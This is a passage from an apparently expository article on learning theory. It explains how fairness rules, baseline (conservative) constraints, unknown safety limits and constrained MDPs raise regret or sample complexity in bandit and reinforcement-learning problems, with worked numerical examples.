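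A rough calculation explains the extra logarithm. After t rounds, an ordinary learner picks whichever option looks better, and it errs mainly in contexts where the options differ by less than about 1/√t. These contexts arise with probability about 1/√t, and a mistake in one loses about 1/√t, so the expected loss in round t is about 1/t. The total over T rounds is about log T. A fair learner must be nearly certain that an option is better before favouring it, so it chooses evenly wherever the difference is below about √(log T/t). Its expected loss is about (log T)/t in round t and log² T in total. Over a million rounds, the fairness rule multiplies regret by about 14, ignoring constants.

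At the other extreme, the delay may never end. In their paper on infinite bandits, Joseph and colleagues describe an infinite set of options with no gap between the best and the next best. Every fair learner's regret on this set grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The best policy is still fair, but a fair learner can't find it, however much data it collects.

### When the best fair policy is harder to learn

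Other fairness rules do change the best policy. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) require similar people to have similar chances of getting each action. If p(x) is the probability of choosing the first of two actions for someone with features x, p may differ between two people by at most L times the distance between their features. A smaller L makes the rule stricter.

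Without the rule, the best policy switches abruptly at the boundary where the two actions are equally good, but the rule forces p to change gradually over a distance of about 1/L, so some people near the boundary get the worse action. They make up about 1/L of the population and lose about 1/L each, so the permanent loss is of order 1/L² when L is large.

Xue and colleagues split the regret, which excludes this permanent loss, into two parts. The ordinary part comes from learning the payouts and is of order √T over T rounds. The other part comes from fairness and is of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)) with d features, so it dominates when there are four or more features. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the ordinary part is 1,000, while the fairness part is 10,000 with four features and about 215,000 with ten. Xue and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for one common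 measure of distance.

The fairness constraint adds regret here because the best fair policy is harder to learn than the best unconstrained one, whereas the extra regret in Joseph and colleagues' examples comes from delays. Finding the best fair policy requires finding the best gradual transition, which depends on how many people are on each side of the boundary at every point along it. Even a learner that knew the payouts exactly would have to estimate this distribution, and the boundary has d − 1 dimensions.

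The worst case need not occur in practice. In symmetric simulations with four features, regret grew roughly like √T, because the best fair policy gave both actions equal probability all along the boundary. When Xue and colleagues made the best policy's probabilities vary along the boundary, regret grew like T^0.65, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3. On the Adult census data, loosening the constraint from L = 0.25 to L = 4 raised accuracy over 32,768 rounds from 74.3 to 76.8 percent. That difference includes the permanent loss and the loss during learning.

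### Whether the rule is too strict

Joseph and colleagues describe their rule as a minimal guarantee because it forbids favouring a worse option but never requires favouring a better one. A learner that always chose at random would satisfy it. Jabbari and colleagues point out that a learner would also satisfy it by favouring group A's applicant whenever that applicant was better and choosing at random whenever group B's applicant was better.

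Both papers defend applying the fairness rule to every decision. UCB makes unfair choices in a shrinking share of rounds, but it can still pass over many people in total for someone less qualified. If a rule allowed a small share of decisions to be unfair, those decisions might all affect the same small group.

These are good reasons to protect people during learning, but they don't show that a learner needs near-certainty before it favours anyone. Someone has to lose out while the learner is still ignorant, and under this rule it is often the better applicants. A bank that is 90 percent sure one applicant is better must still toss a coin, so the better applicant loses half the time. In the hard case for bandits, the best group gets only one loan in k for about k³ rounds.

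Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, think the rule is too weak in another respect, because it lets a learner always choose a group that is only slightly better on average. In their example, one option always gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.8, so the rule lets a learner choose it every time. Liu and colleagues want the learner to choose each option with the probability that it turns out best, which is 60 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second. That policy averages 0.92 per round, a permanent loss of 0.08 per round compared with always choosing the first.

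Another proposed version defines fairness by the learner's current beliefs. If the learner expects two options to have similar payouts, it must give them similar chances of being chosen. A form of Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible payout for each option and picks the option with the highest draw, satisfies this from the first round. The learner can then act on partial evidence in proportion to the strength of that evidence. However, this version doesn't protect people when the learner's beliefs are wrong.

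*Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (2021) instead treats violations of fairness as a second kind of regret. Ideally, the learner chooses options according to their merit. It may depart from this ideal at first, as long as the total departure grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The paper's algorithms achieve this under some conditions on how merit depends on payouts.

Ignoring small differences in quality, as in Jabbari and colleagues' second relaxation, would also help in the basic bandit problem. If a learner may ignore differences below α, it needs only about 1/α² plays of each arm before choosing the one with the highest estimate. With 100 arms and an α of 0.1, that takes about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with a million under the exact rule. However, a group whose quality is slightly higher than another's could then lose out to it every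 time.

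## Learning without falling below a known baseline

A company that installs a learning system usually knows how much its older system earns, and it may require the new one never to fall far behind. The best available policy always meets this requirement because it earns at least as much as the old system. As with Joseph and colleagues' fairness rule, any loss from the requirement therefore arises during learning, when the learner must try options that may be worse than the old system to find a better one.

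Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, turned this requirement into a bandit problem. Their fictional company earns a little money from each click on its website and can't afford to be more than 10 percent below its current revenue at any time. The current design is the default arm, which earns a known average of μ₀ per round. There are also K alternative designs with unknown averages. If μ(s) is the average reward of the arm played in round s, the learner must ensure that

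μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t

after every round t, with high probability. For the company, α is 0.1.

### Saving up and spending

The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget, which must never become negative. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.45. Each round on the default adds 0.05 to the budget, and a round on an alternative that earns nothing removes 0.45, so nine rounds on the default offset one such failure. Building up a budget this way does not help when the limits are unknown and must be met at every step.

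The simplest algorithm, BudgetFirst, plays only the default until the budget could cover all the regret an ordinary bandit algorithm might have over the whole run. It then switches permanently to the ordinary algorithm. If that algorithm's regret is at most R, building this budget takes R/(αμ₀) rounds, or 20R in the example. When the default is clearly worse than the best arm, each of these rounds adds to regret, so the constraint multiplies regret by about 20.

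Wu and colleagues' better algorithm, Conservative UCB, alternates between building up its budget and exploring. In each round it finds the arm that the standard UCB algorithm would play and pessimistically estimates what the budget would be after playing it. If the estimate is at least zero, it plays that arm, and otherwise it plays the default. In the example, it can first try an alternative in round 10, even though its estimate must count an untested arm as earning nothing.

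Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of Conservative UCB after T rounds is at most √(KT) + K/(αμ₀), where the first term is the ordinary regret and the second is added by the constraint. With ten alternatives and αμ₀ = 0.05, the second term is 200. The first is about 316 after 10,000 rounds and 3,162 after a million, so the constraint adds 63 percent to the bound at 10,000 rounds but only 6 percent at a million. BudgetFirst would spend about 6,300 of the first 10,000 rounds on the default before trying anything else.

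The added term doesn't grow with T because the learner eventually stops needing the default. It soon drops alternatives that are much worse than the best arm, and those close to the best arm earn more than the default, which refills the budget. When the default is worse than the best arm by Δ₀, each alternative uses up at most about 1/Δ₀ of the budget. Each round on the default restores αμ₀, so the learner needs about K/(Δ₀αμ₀) such rounds. Each one adds Δ₀ to regret, for a total of about K/(αμ₀). If Δ₀ is 0.1, for example, the learner plays the default about 2,000 times and loses 0.1 each time, which adds about 200 to regret.

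The order of the bound stays the same if the learner also has to estimate the default's average. The bound is worse if an adversary chooses the alternatives' rewards, because the added term in Wu and colleagues' guarantee is then of order K/(αμ₀)², or 4,000 in the example. They don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

### The least the constraint can cost

Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Suppose an algorithm's expected total reward after T rounds is at least (1 − α)μ₀T, whatever the alternatives' averages are. Then, if T is large enough and μ₀ is not too close to 0 or 1, there are some averages for which its expected regret is at least the larger of

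K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2.

To see where the first term comes from, suppose α is 0.01, the default earns 0.5 per round, and there are ten alternatives and 4,000 rounds. The learner may fall behind the default by at most 0.005 × 4,000 = 20. Suppose every alternative is worse than the default by 0.125. Rewards are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, so the learner has to play an alternative more than 16 times to rule out that it is better by 0.125. Sixteen plays of each alternative lose 2, or 20 for all ten, which is the whole allowance. The learner therefore can't test every alternative properly. If an alternative it neglects is in fact better by 0.125, staying with the default loses 500 over the run.

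In general, this reasoning gives a loss of K/(4αμ₀). The full proof guarantees less, about 39 in this example, while the term that doesn't involve the constraint gives 28.

The upper bound is the sum of the two terms, which is at most twice the larger term, and the lower bound is the larger term. Conservative UCB is therefore optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors. The constraint raises the lower bound only while K/(αμ₀) exceeds √(KT). With ten alternatives, a default reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, that means runs shorter than 4,000 rounds, ignoring constants. In longer runs, the worst-case regret has the same order with or without the constraint.

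### Loose estimates and rare checks

In simulations, much of the extra regret came from pessimistic estimates of the budget, and little from the constraint itself. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, ran Conservative UCB on problems with ten arms, with the fourth-best arm as the default and α set to 0.05. Given its true budget, the algorithm had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB, but its regret was much higher when it had to estimate the budget.

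Two changes then improved the algorithm. The first was to estimate total past reward from what the learner had actually received, instead of adding up pessimistic estimates for each arm. This reduced regret by 43 percent over a million rounds. The second was to look for another arm that satisfied the baseline constraint before falling back on the default, which reduced regret by 12 percent. Together, the changes more than halved regret. These figures come from the one of 70 simulated problems where the improved algorithm had the smallest advantage.

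A manager may also check the total only every few days. The learner can then fall below the required total between checks, as long as playing the default until the next check would make up the shortfall. In the website example with checks every 1,000 rounds, the learner could explore freely for the first 100 rounds even if it earned nothing. It would then be 45 below the required total, and playing the default for the remaining 900 rounds would make that up.

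Garcelon and colleagues proved that the added term in their regret bound falls to zero if the checks are far enough apart. For ten arms with rewards of 0 or 1, a default reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the constants in the proof require more than a billion rounds between checks. In experiments of 20,000 rounds, however, the extra regret over UCB shrank as the checks became rarer. With data on how people rated jokes, checking every 5,000 to 12,000 rounds out of 100,000 brought regret closer to that of an unconstrained learner. But the learner has to know when the next check will come. If a check could come at any time, the learner must meet the constraint after every round.

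This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' lower bound, which holds even if the constraint applies only to the final total. A run with such long gaps is also long enough for ordinary regret to exceed K/(αμ₀), so the lower bound no longer shows that the constraint increases regret.

### Learning from preferences

Search engines and chatbots often learn from comparisons, in which a user sees two options and picks one. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a baseline constraint for this kind of learning. An option's score is its probability of beating the best one available, so the best option scores 0.5. After every round, the scores of the better option in each pair shown so far must add up to at least 1 − α times what the baseline's options would have scored.

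Comparisons reveal only how much better one option is than another, but an older safety test for numerical rewards needs their absolute level. Deb and colleagues proved that using this test unchanged with comparisons can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their own test uses the gap between an option and the best one, which comparisons reveal.

Falling back on the baseline is also harder. If the system pairs the baseline's option with itself, the user's choice is random and gives the learner no information. Deb and colleagues instead pair it with an option that makes the comparison informative. This satisfies their constraint, which counts only the better option in each pair, but users may still see one poor option.

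They tested two algorithms over 10,000 rounds, one for linear measures of quality and one for more general measures.

| | Linear | General |
|---|---|---|
| Required share of the baseline's score | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Early share, unconstrained learner | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Lowest share, conservative learner | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret of conservative learner, relative to unconstrained | 1.39 | 2.69 |
| Regret of always choosing the baseline, relative to unconstrained | 4.9 | 6.6 |

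The unconstrained learners broke the constraint only in roughly the first 100 rounds of the linear test and the first 190 of the general one. The conservative learners stayed well above the required share, so some of their extra regret probably came from excessive caution, as in Garcelon and colleagues' simulations. When the constraint was looser or there were fewer options, the general algorithm did at least as well as its unconstrained counterpart.

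In the linear case, the theory bounds the added regret by an amount that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so the ratio of 1.39 may well fall in longer runs. The safety results are only empirical, because Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms beyond the settings their proofs cover.

### A fixed allowance, with every reward visible

A percentage constraint lets the total shortfall grow over time, up to 50,000 over a million rounds in the website example. A stricter owner might allow only a fixed total loss relative to the default, however long the learner runs. Whether the learner can stay within that limit and still find the best option depends on what it observes.

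An investor can see the returns on every stock, including those not in the portfolio. With this kind of feedback, called full information, the learner can follow the default while watching how the alternatives do. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, describes a result by Hutter and Poland for this setting. The learner gives each option i an initial weight ρ_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and its regret against option i is at most of order √(T log(1/ρ_i)).

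Suppose the default gets a weight of 1 − 1/T and ten alternatives share the rest equally. For the default, log(1/ρ) is about 1/T, so regret against it is about 1. Over a million rounds, regret against each alternative is about 4,000, compared with 1,500 if all the weights were equal. The learner is almost certain not to fall behind the default on average, and its overall regret is less than three times what it would be with equal weights.

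*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) cites a 2008 theorem by Even-Dar and colleagues about a default that splits its choices evenly between two options. Any learner whose regret against the best option is of order √T must, in the worst case, also lose order √T against this default. To keep its loss against the default constant, a learner must therefore accept slightly more than order √T regret against the best option.

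*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that protects a default under full information without knowing in advance how long it will run. Over T rounds, its loss against the default is of order log² T. Its overall regret is close to √T even when an adversary chooses the rewards, provided the adversary doesn't react too strongly to the learner's past choices. If the rewards follow a fixed distribution with one clear best option, regret is only of order log² T. Hu and colleagues call the loss against the default nearly constant, which slightly overstates the result, since log² T is about 190 after a million rounds.

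### A fixed allowance, with only one reward visible

The website owner sees only how the displayed design performs. Lattimore proved that a fixed allowance for regret against one arm increases regret against other arms far more in this case. If a learner's worst-case regret over T rounds against one of K arms is B, its worst-case regret against some other arm is at least of order KT/B.

With ten arms and a million rounds, a learner that treats all arms alike can keep its regret against each arm to about 3,162. Reducing the regret against one arm to 100 raises the regret against another to about 100,000. Reducing it to 10 raises the other to a million, a constant loss in every round. So if the default is a single arm and the allowed loss is constant, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case, and the learner may never find the better arm.

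The following argument resembles the proof of Wu and colleagues' lower bound. Detecting that an arm is better by Δ takes about 1/Δ² plays. If all the other arms are worse by Δ, testing them loses about K/Δ in total. A learner that can lose only B must therefore ignore any advantage smaller than about K/B, and missing an advantage of that size loses KT/B over T rounds.

The same formula shows why a percentage constraint adds so much less regret. Such a constraint allows a loss of B = αμ₀T by the end of the run, so KT/B becomes K/(αμ₀), the added term for Conservative UCB. This term stays fixed because the allowed loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

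### Defaults that try every action

Lattimore's result applies to a default that always plays the same arm. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) considers defaults that choose actions at random, each with probability at least δ. Its algorithm loses a total of at most 1 on average over the whole run relative to such a default, even if an adversary chooses the rewards. The algorithm's regret against the best action is at most of order √T/δ, ignoring logarithms. This is possible because following the default already tests every action about δT times, at no loss relative to the default.

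The algorithm adapts phased aggression, a method that Even-Dar and colleagues devised for the full-information setting. In each round, it follows an ordinary learning algorithm with probability w and the default otherwise. At first, w is 1/R, where R is a bound on the learning algorithm's regret. When the estimates show that the default has fallen more than 2R behind the best action, w doubles and the learning algorithm restarts.

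In the first phase, the learning algorithm can fall at most R behind the default, but it makes only a share 1/R of the decisions, so the expected loss is at most 1. If the phase ends, the default is 2R behind the best action and the learning algorithm is at most R behind that action, so the learning algorithm has beaten the default by at least R. At a share of 1/R, this is a gain of at least 1. The second phase can lose at most 2, after a gain of at least 1, and it gains at least 2 if it ends. The third phase can lose at most 4, after total gains of at least 3. The overall loss therefore never exceeds 1.

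Müller and colleagues designed the algorithm for games such as rock-paper-scissors, where choosing each move a third of the time never loses on average but can't exploit a weak opponent. They tested it over 1,000 rounds of Kuhn poker, a three-card game. It didn't lose money to either a standard learning algorithm or the safe equilibrium strategy. Against two of three weak opponents, it began as cautiously as the equilibrium strategy and then won at almost the best possible rate. Against the third, it did only slightly better than the equilibrium strategy.

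The equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker never takes some actions, so Müller and colleagues removed them from the learner's options. Developers can do the same with any default strategy that never takes certain actions, but the learner then can't discover that an excluded action is better.

### The price of a rarely tried action

Müller and colleagues also proved that, for some defaults, any algorithm with constant loss against the default has worst-case regret of at least order √(T/δ). Their upper bound was higher, at √T/δ. With a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the two bounds are 10,000 and 100,000, ignoring constants. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) closed this gap with an algorithm that achieves the lower rate, up to logarithmic factors.

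If the default chooses evenly among K actions, δ is 1/K and the rate is √(KT), the same as without protection for the default, up to logarithmic factors. As δ falls towards 1/T, the rate rises to T, the linear regret that Lattimore proved for a single arm.

An owner whose current system always takes the same action can't get around Lattimore's result by adding some randomness and treating the randomized policy as the default. Suppose there are ten actions, and the new default takes each of the nine others 1 percent of the time. If each of those earns 0.1 less than the usual action, the new default earns 0.009 less per round than the old one, or 9,000 less over a million rounds. The algorithm protects only against falling below the new default. This guarantee is most valuable where the existing policy already varies its choices for other reasons, as in games.

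Prudent-Banker also handles delayed feedback, such as medical results that arrive long after treatment. Until results arrive, the default can look better, or exploration safer, than it is. The algorithm therefore requires stronger evidence before it relies less on the default, and the required strength grows as delays accumulate. If D is the sum of the delays over all rounds, regret is of order √(T/δ) + √(D/δ), and the loss against the default is of order log D. If every result arrives 100 rounds late, D is 100T and regret is about 11 times as high as without delay. Hu and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better.

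In simulations with 100 arms and 50,000 rounds, Prudent-Banker's loss relative to the default stayed bounded under two patterns of delay. But the default already put about 90 percent probability on the arm that turned out to be best, so the test is better evidence that the algorithm is safe than that it can find improvements.

Requiring the default to try every action is impractical when actions are combinations. A road network can have so many routes that any default must give some of them a tiny probability. In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, Hu and colleagues consider learners that observe the delay on each road they use, and require only that every road be on some route the default sometimes takes. The default need never take the best route. Their algorithm, DUET, then loses only order log T against the default, and its regret against the best route is close to √T. If the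 default leaves some roads untried, keeping the loss to order log T can force a regret of order T/log T, as Lattimore's formula gives when B is log T.

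## Learning under safety limits that must themselves be learned

A learner under a baseline constraint can offset risky rounds with safe ones, but other limits apply to each action separately. Low doses for earlier patients, for example, don't make up for a toxic dose given to a later one. If the learner doesn't know which doses are toxic, it has to learn the limit while keeping every dose within it.

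Regret is again the loss compared with the best allowed action, so it includes only what the learner loses through ignorance, including ignorance of where the limit is.

### Growing a safe set

Suppose a hospital tests a drug whose side effects have an average severity equal to the dose times an unknown slope. This average must never exceed 1. The hospital knows from similar drugs that the slope is at most 1, so any dose up to 1 is safe. The true slope is 0.2, so every dose up to 5 is safe, but the hospital doesn't know that yet.

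The hospital starts by giving 100 patients a dose of 1. If individual measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of 0.1. Suppose the average is 0.2. Allowing two standard errors for chance, the hospital can take the slope to be at most 0.4, so doses up to 2.5 are safe. Higher doses give a clearer signal, so another 100 patients at 2.5 reduce the standard error of the slope to 0.04. The slope is now at most 0.28, which extends the safe range to about 3.6. A third group at that dose extends it to about 3.9. With more patients, the range slowly approaches 5.

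*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) extended this idea to actions with many components. Both the loss and the limited quantity are linear in the action, with the same unknown coefficients. The paper's algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first plays random actions from a small region that is safe for every plausible set of coefficients. It then estimates the coefficients and puts a confidence region around the estimate. After that, it considers only actions that meet the limit for every set of coefficients in the region, and picks the one with the lowest loss under the most favorable coefficients in the region.

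### An upper bound that later algorithms beat

The best safe action may lie outside what the learner can show to be safe. How much this matters depends on the safety gap, the distance between that action and the limit. If the gap is positive and the learner knows its size, then in a run of T rounds, a first phase of order log T rounds is long enough for the learner to show that the best action is safe. Regret over the whole run is then of order √T, as it would be without the limit.

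If the gap is zero, the best action lies exactly on the limit, and no finite amount of data can show that it is safe. Amani and colleagues proved an upper bound of order T^(2/3) on the regret over T rounds in this case. A first phase of n rounds loses about n in reward and leaves an error of about 1/√n in the estimated limit. Staying that far back from the limit loses about T/√n over the remaining rounds. The total loss is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), and it then grows at the same rate as for a bandit player who must fix the exploration schedule in advance.

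The zero-gap case also matters most because, with a linear loss and a convex set of actions, the gap is zero whenever the limit lowers the best achievable performance. A positive gap means that the constraint is slack. If a better action existed beyond the limit, a small step towards it from the best safe action would stay within the limit and reduce the loss, which contradicts that action being the best safe one.

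It would be easy to read T^(2/3) as the price of safety, but it is only what one algorithm guarantees. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, list several later algorithms that, with high probability, never break the limit and have a regret of about √T, multiplied by

1 + (reward gap of the known safe action) / (safety margin of the known safe action).

The reward gap is how much less the known safe action earns than the best one, and the margin is how far that action stays inside the limit. With a reward gap of 0.5, the multiplier is 6 when the margin is 0.1 and 51 when the margin is 0.01. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because Pacchiano and colleagues, cited by Gangrade and Saligrama, proved that regret must grow as the margin shrinks.

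These algorithms do better because they keep learning about the limit while they collect reward. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) shows how this works for linear limits. In each round, the learner picks a promising action that might be safe and scales it back towards a known safe action until it is sure to meet the limit. The scaled-back action still provides information about the original one, just as a dose of 3.6 helps to measure the slope that determines whether 5 is safe. After t rounds, the error in the estimated limit is about 1/√t. To allow for this error, the learner moves a share 1/(margin × √t) of the way to the safe action and loses that share of the reward gap. Over T rounds, the total loss is of order √T times the ratio of the reward gap to the margin. An earlier algorithm by Chaudhary and Kalathil for almost the same problem explored first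 and exploited afterwards, and its loss bound was of order T^(2/3).

The later algorithms are not fully comparable with Safe-LUCB because their learner receives a noisy measurement of the limited quantity after each action, whereas Amani and colleagues' learner sees only the loss. In their setting, the learner may find out a lot about a nearly optimal action's loss by taking it but little about its safety, so separate exploration may be necessary. Amani and colleagues left open whether T^(2/3) can be improved there, and the later algorithms don't settle the question.

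### When safe actions reveal nothing about the rest

A safe set can grow only if safe actions provide information about untested ones. Sridharan and Yoo proved that without such information, safe learning can fail permanently.

Suppose a learner starts with a set P of safe actions, and even knowing the exact safety value of every action in P would not be enough to identify a safe action outside it. Suppose also that every action in P is worse than the best safe action by at least c. Then any learner that must, with high probability, be safe in every round has regret of at least cT over T rounds.

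To leave P, the learner would have to take an action that might be unsafe, and no observation inside P can show that the action is safe. The learner therefore stays in P and loses at least c in every round.

In the drug trial, this would happen if the hospital had no upper limit on the slope. It could be sure only of a dose of zero. Patients who receive that dose have no side effects whatever the slope is, so the trial would never get any further. The same thing happens with two unrelated drugs when the hospital knows only that the first is safe, because testing the first gives no information about the second. If the second is in fact safe and better by 0.1 per patient, the hospital loses 100,000 over a million patients.

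This loss is unusual because the constraint permits the best action, yet neither more data nor more computation can eliminate the loss. The learner needs knowledge from outside the trial, such as a bound on the slope or results from animal tests. For problems with finitely many actions, Sridharan and Yoo supply this knowledge by assuming that any two candidate constraints differ by at least a fixed amount on some action the learner already knows to be safe. The learner can then repeat informative safe actions until only one candidate remains.

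Their general theorem covers the cases in between. It compares the reward the learner gives up by playing a safe action instead of a promising one with the information the safe action yields about the limit. If the lost reward is always at most a constant times the information gained, total regret stays manageable, because the amount to learn about the limit is finite. If the lost reward keeps exceeding that amount on average, no matter how the learner chooses its safe actions, regret grows in proportion to T. This lower bound is asymptotic, so it doesn't give a figure for a run of a particular length.

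The impossibility result also assumes a strict notion of safety, in which the learner must avoid every action that would be unsafe under any constraint it can't rule out. A hospital with good reason to think that most drugs of a certain type are harmless might accept a small risk of being wrong about the next one. The theorem doesn't apply to that hospital.

### Tolerating a few violations

The difficulty disappears if the learner may sometimes break the limit, as long as the total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Sridharan and Yoo's learner can then play any action that might be safe. When an action turns out to be unsafe, the learner can estimate the limit more precisely, so violations become smaller. For linear limits, both regret and total violation are of order √T, ignoring logarithms and the number of dimensions.

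Gangrade and Saligrama call this soft enforcement. One of their algorithms needs neither a known safe action nor a positive margin, and its regret doesn't depend on the margin. They also quote a lower bound under which regret and total violation can't both grow more slowly than √T. Soft enforcement therefore accepts some harm to avoid losing reward. That may suit an operator whose limit is a power budget, but a hospital that must avoid toxic doses can't accept it.

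Unknown limits also add computation. In each round, the learner must find the best action among those that are or might be safe. This problem is NP-hard in earlier algorithms for soft enforcement. Gangrade and Saligrama add random noise to the learner's estimates of the reward and the limit, and treat the results as correct. Each round then requires only optimisation under linear constraints, which can be done efficiently. With d dimensions, the regret bound is √d times as large as that of the NP-hard method.

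### Finding the best safe action

Sometimes only the final choice matters, not the rewards earned during the trial. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a telecommunications company testing power settings for its base stations. The company can accept a costly trial, but it must maintain a minimum quality of service throughout. The question is how many tests it needs to identify the best safe setting.

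The learner can take any action at partial strength, and one strength is known to be safe for every action. It first samples at that strength until the best safe action falls within the set of actions it can show to be safe. It then concentrates on telling the leading candidates apart. The first phase adds a term to the number of samples.

Weak actions are slow to learn from because the differences between them are smaller while the noise is unchanged. At a tenth of full strength, the differences are a tenth as large, so measuring them with the same relative precision takes 100 times as many samples. But as with Safe-LUCB, the extra term is part of an upper bound. Shang and colleagues say that the lower bound under safety constraints isn't clear, so a better algorithm might need fewer samples.

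### Limits on a total over many steps

Many systems make decisions in sequence. For example, a wireless sensor decides in each period whether to transmit, and each transmission drains the battery needed for later ones. At each step of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the learner observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a cost, each between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The learner tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps among those whose expected total cost is at most b.

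This limit is less strict than one that applies to every action, because a policy may have a high cost in some episodes if its cost is low enough in others. The learner still has to find out each policy's cost, since it doesn't know how actions change the state.

The Slater constant, ζ, is the margin by which the safest policy stays below the limit. If the limit is 6 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 5, ζ is 1. The largest possible value of ζ is H, which it can reach only when the limit is H, a limit no policy could exceed.

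Researchers distinguish two goals, relaxed feasibility and strict feasibility. Both require the learned policy's reward to be within ε of that of the best policy that meets the limit. Relaxed feasibility also allows the learned policy to exceed the limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no violation. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) uses both definitions for CMDPs with a linear structure.

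Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, found how much data each goal takes when the learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. With S states and A actions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples is

SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility, and SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility.

(They discount future rewards instead of stopping after H steps, so H here stands for the horizon, 1/(1 − γ).) The first figure is also the known lower bound for problems with no constraint, so a relaxed limit needs no extra data. Vaswani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for the second figure, so strict feasibility takes H²/ζ² times as much data in the worst case.

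Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, achieved the same rates without a simulator. Their learner has to play whole episodes and can't jump to a state of its choice. The lower bound for learning with a simulator still applies, because a simulator can play out episodes, so an online learner that beat the bound could be run on a simulator and beat it there too.

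The table shows what this means for a problem with 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and an ε of 0.1.

| Goal | ζ | Data relative to no constraint | Episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | any | 1 | 100 million |
| Strict | 10 | 1 | 100 million |
| Strict | 1 | 100 | 10 billion |
| Strict | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |

### Why a thin margin is expensive

The learner can only estimate the quantity that a policy must keep within the safety limit b. If its estimates may be wrong by up to e, it has to aim for b − e to be sure of meeting the limit. Aiming lower reduces the reward at a rate given by the Lagrange multiplier, λ, so the loss is about λe.

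The largest possible value of the multiplier is H/ζ. To lower the expected cost by e, the learner can follow the best policy most of the time and switch to the safest one in a fraction e/ζ of episodes. Each of those episodes loses at most H, the highest possible total reward, so the expected loss is at most He/ζ. To keep that below ε, the learner must estimate costs to within about εζ/H. Estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so making it H/ζ times smaller takes H²/ζ² times as much data.

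Under relaxed feasibility, the learner can violate the limit by a fraction of ε. It therefore needs to estimate costs only to within about ε, the same precision it already needs for rewards.

The multiplier can also be far below H/ζ, even when ζ is small, if safer policies earn nearly as much reward as the best one. The factor H²/ζ² applies to the hardest problem with a given margin, so a developer's own problem may be easier.

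Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the hard case with two options. One earns a reward of H but exceeds the cost limit by ζ, and the other earns nothing but stays below the limit by ζ. The best policy within the limit chooses each option half the time, so it earns H/2 on average and its average cost equals the limit.

When H = 10 and ζ = 0.1, a learner that overestimates the cost of the second option by 0.01 has to choose that option 52.6 percent of the time to meet the limit according to its estimates. This reduces its reward from 5 to 4.74, a loss of 0.26. With ζ = 1, the same error would reduce the reward by only 0.025.

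The full proof uses SA + 1 problems with the same structure. One is a reference, and each of the others differs from it in a single transition probability, for one action in one state. The difference is tiny, but it affects which policies meet the limit and earn enough reward. A learner that succeeds on all these problems has to sample every action in every state enough times to detect such a difference, about H⁵/(ζ²ε²) times each.

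### What a strict guarantee covers

Strict feasibility applies to the policy that is returned, not to how the learner behaves during learning. This hardly matters with a simulator, because no real episode takes place, but in Liu, Li and Yang's setting the episodes are real and some may exceed the limit.

These algorithms use the method of Lagrange multipliers, raising the penalty on cost whenever the current policy seems too costly and lowering it otherwise. After many rounds they return a mixture of policies, and whoever uses it draws one at random. The mixture's expected cost is the average of the individual policies' costs, so it can be within the limit even if some of the policies exceed it.

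Liu and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it used in its learning episodes. If the mixture meets the limit, the expected costs of those episodes also met it on average. This guarantee is useful for a battery or a budget, but it would not protect a patient in an early episode. It also doesn't cover lasting damage, since every episode starts afresh. Other algorithms start with a policy already known to be safe. Liu and colleagues quote a regret bound for one of them that is inversely proportional to that policy's safety margin, much as in linear bandits.

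Whether strict feasibility is worth 100 or 10,000 times as much data depends on where the limit came from. If a regulator set the limit well below the level at which harm begins, exceeding it by a small ε does no harm, and relaxed feasibility is enough. A developer with a hard limit can instead apply a relaxed method to a slightly tighter limit. But to lose little reward, the developer has to tighten the limit only slightly, and that takes the same precision that makes strict feasibility require so much data.

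### Systems that never stop

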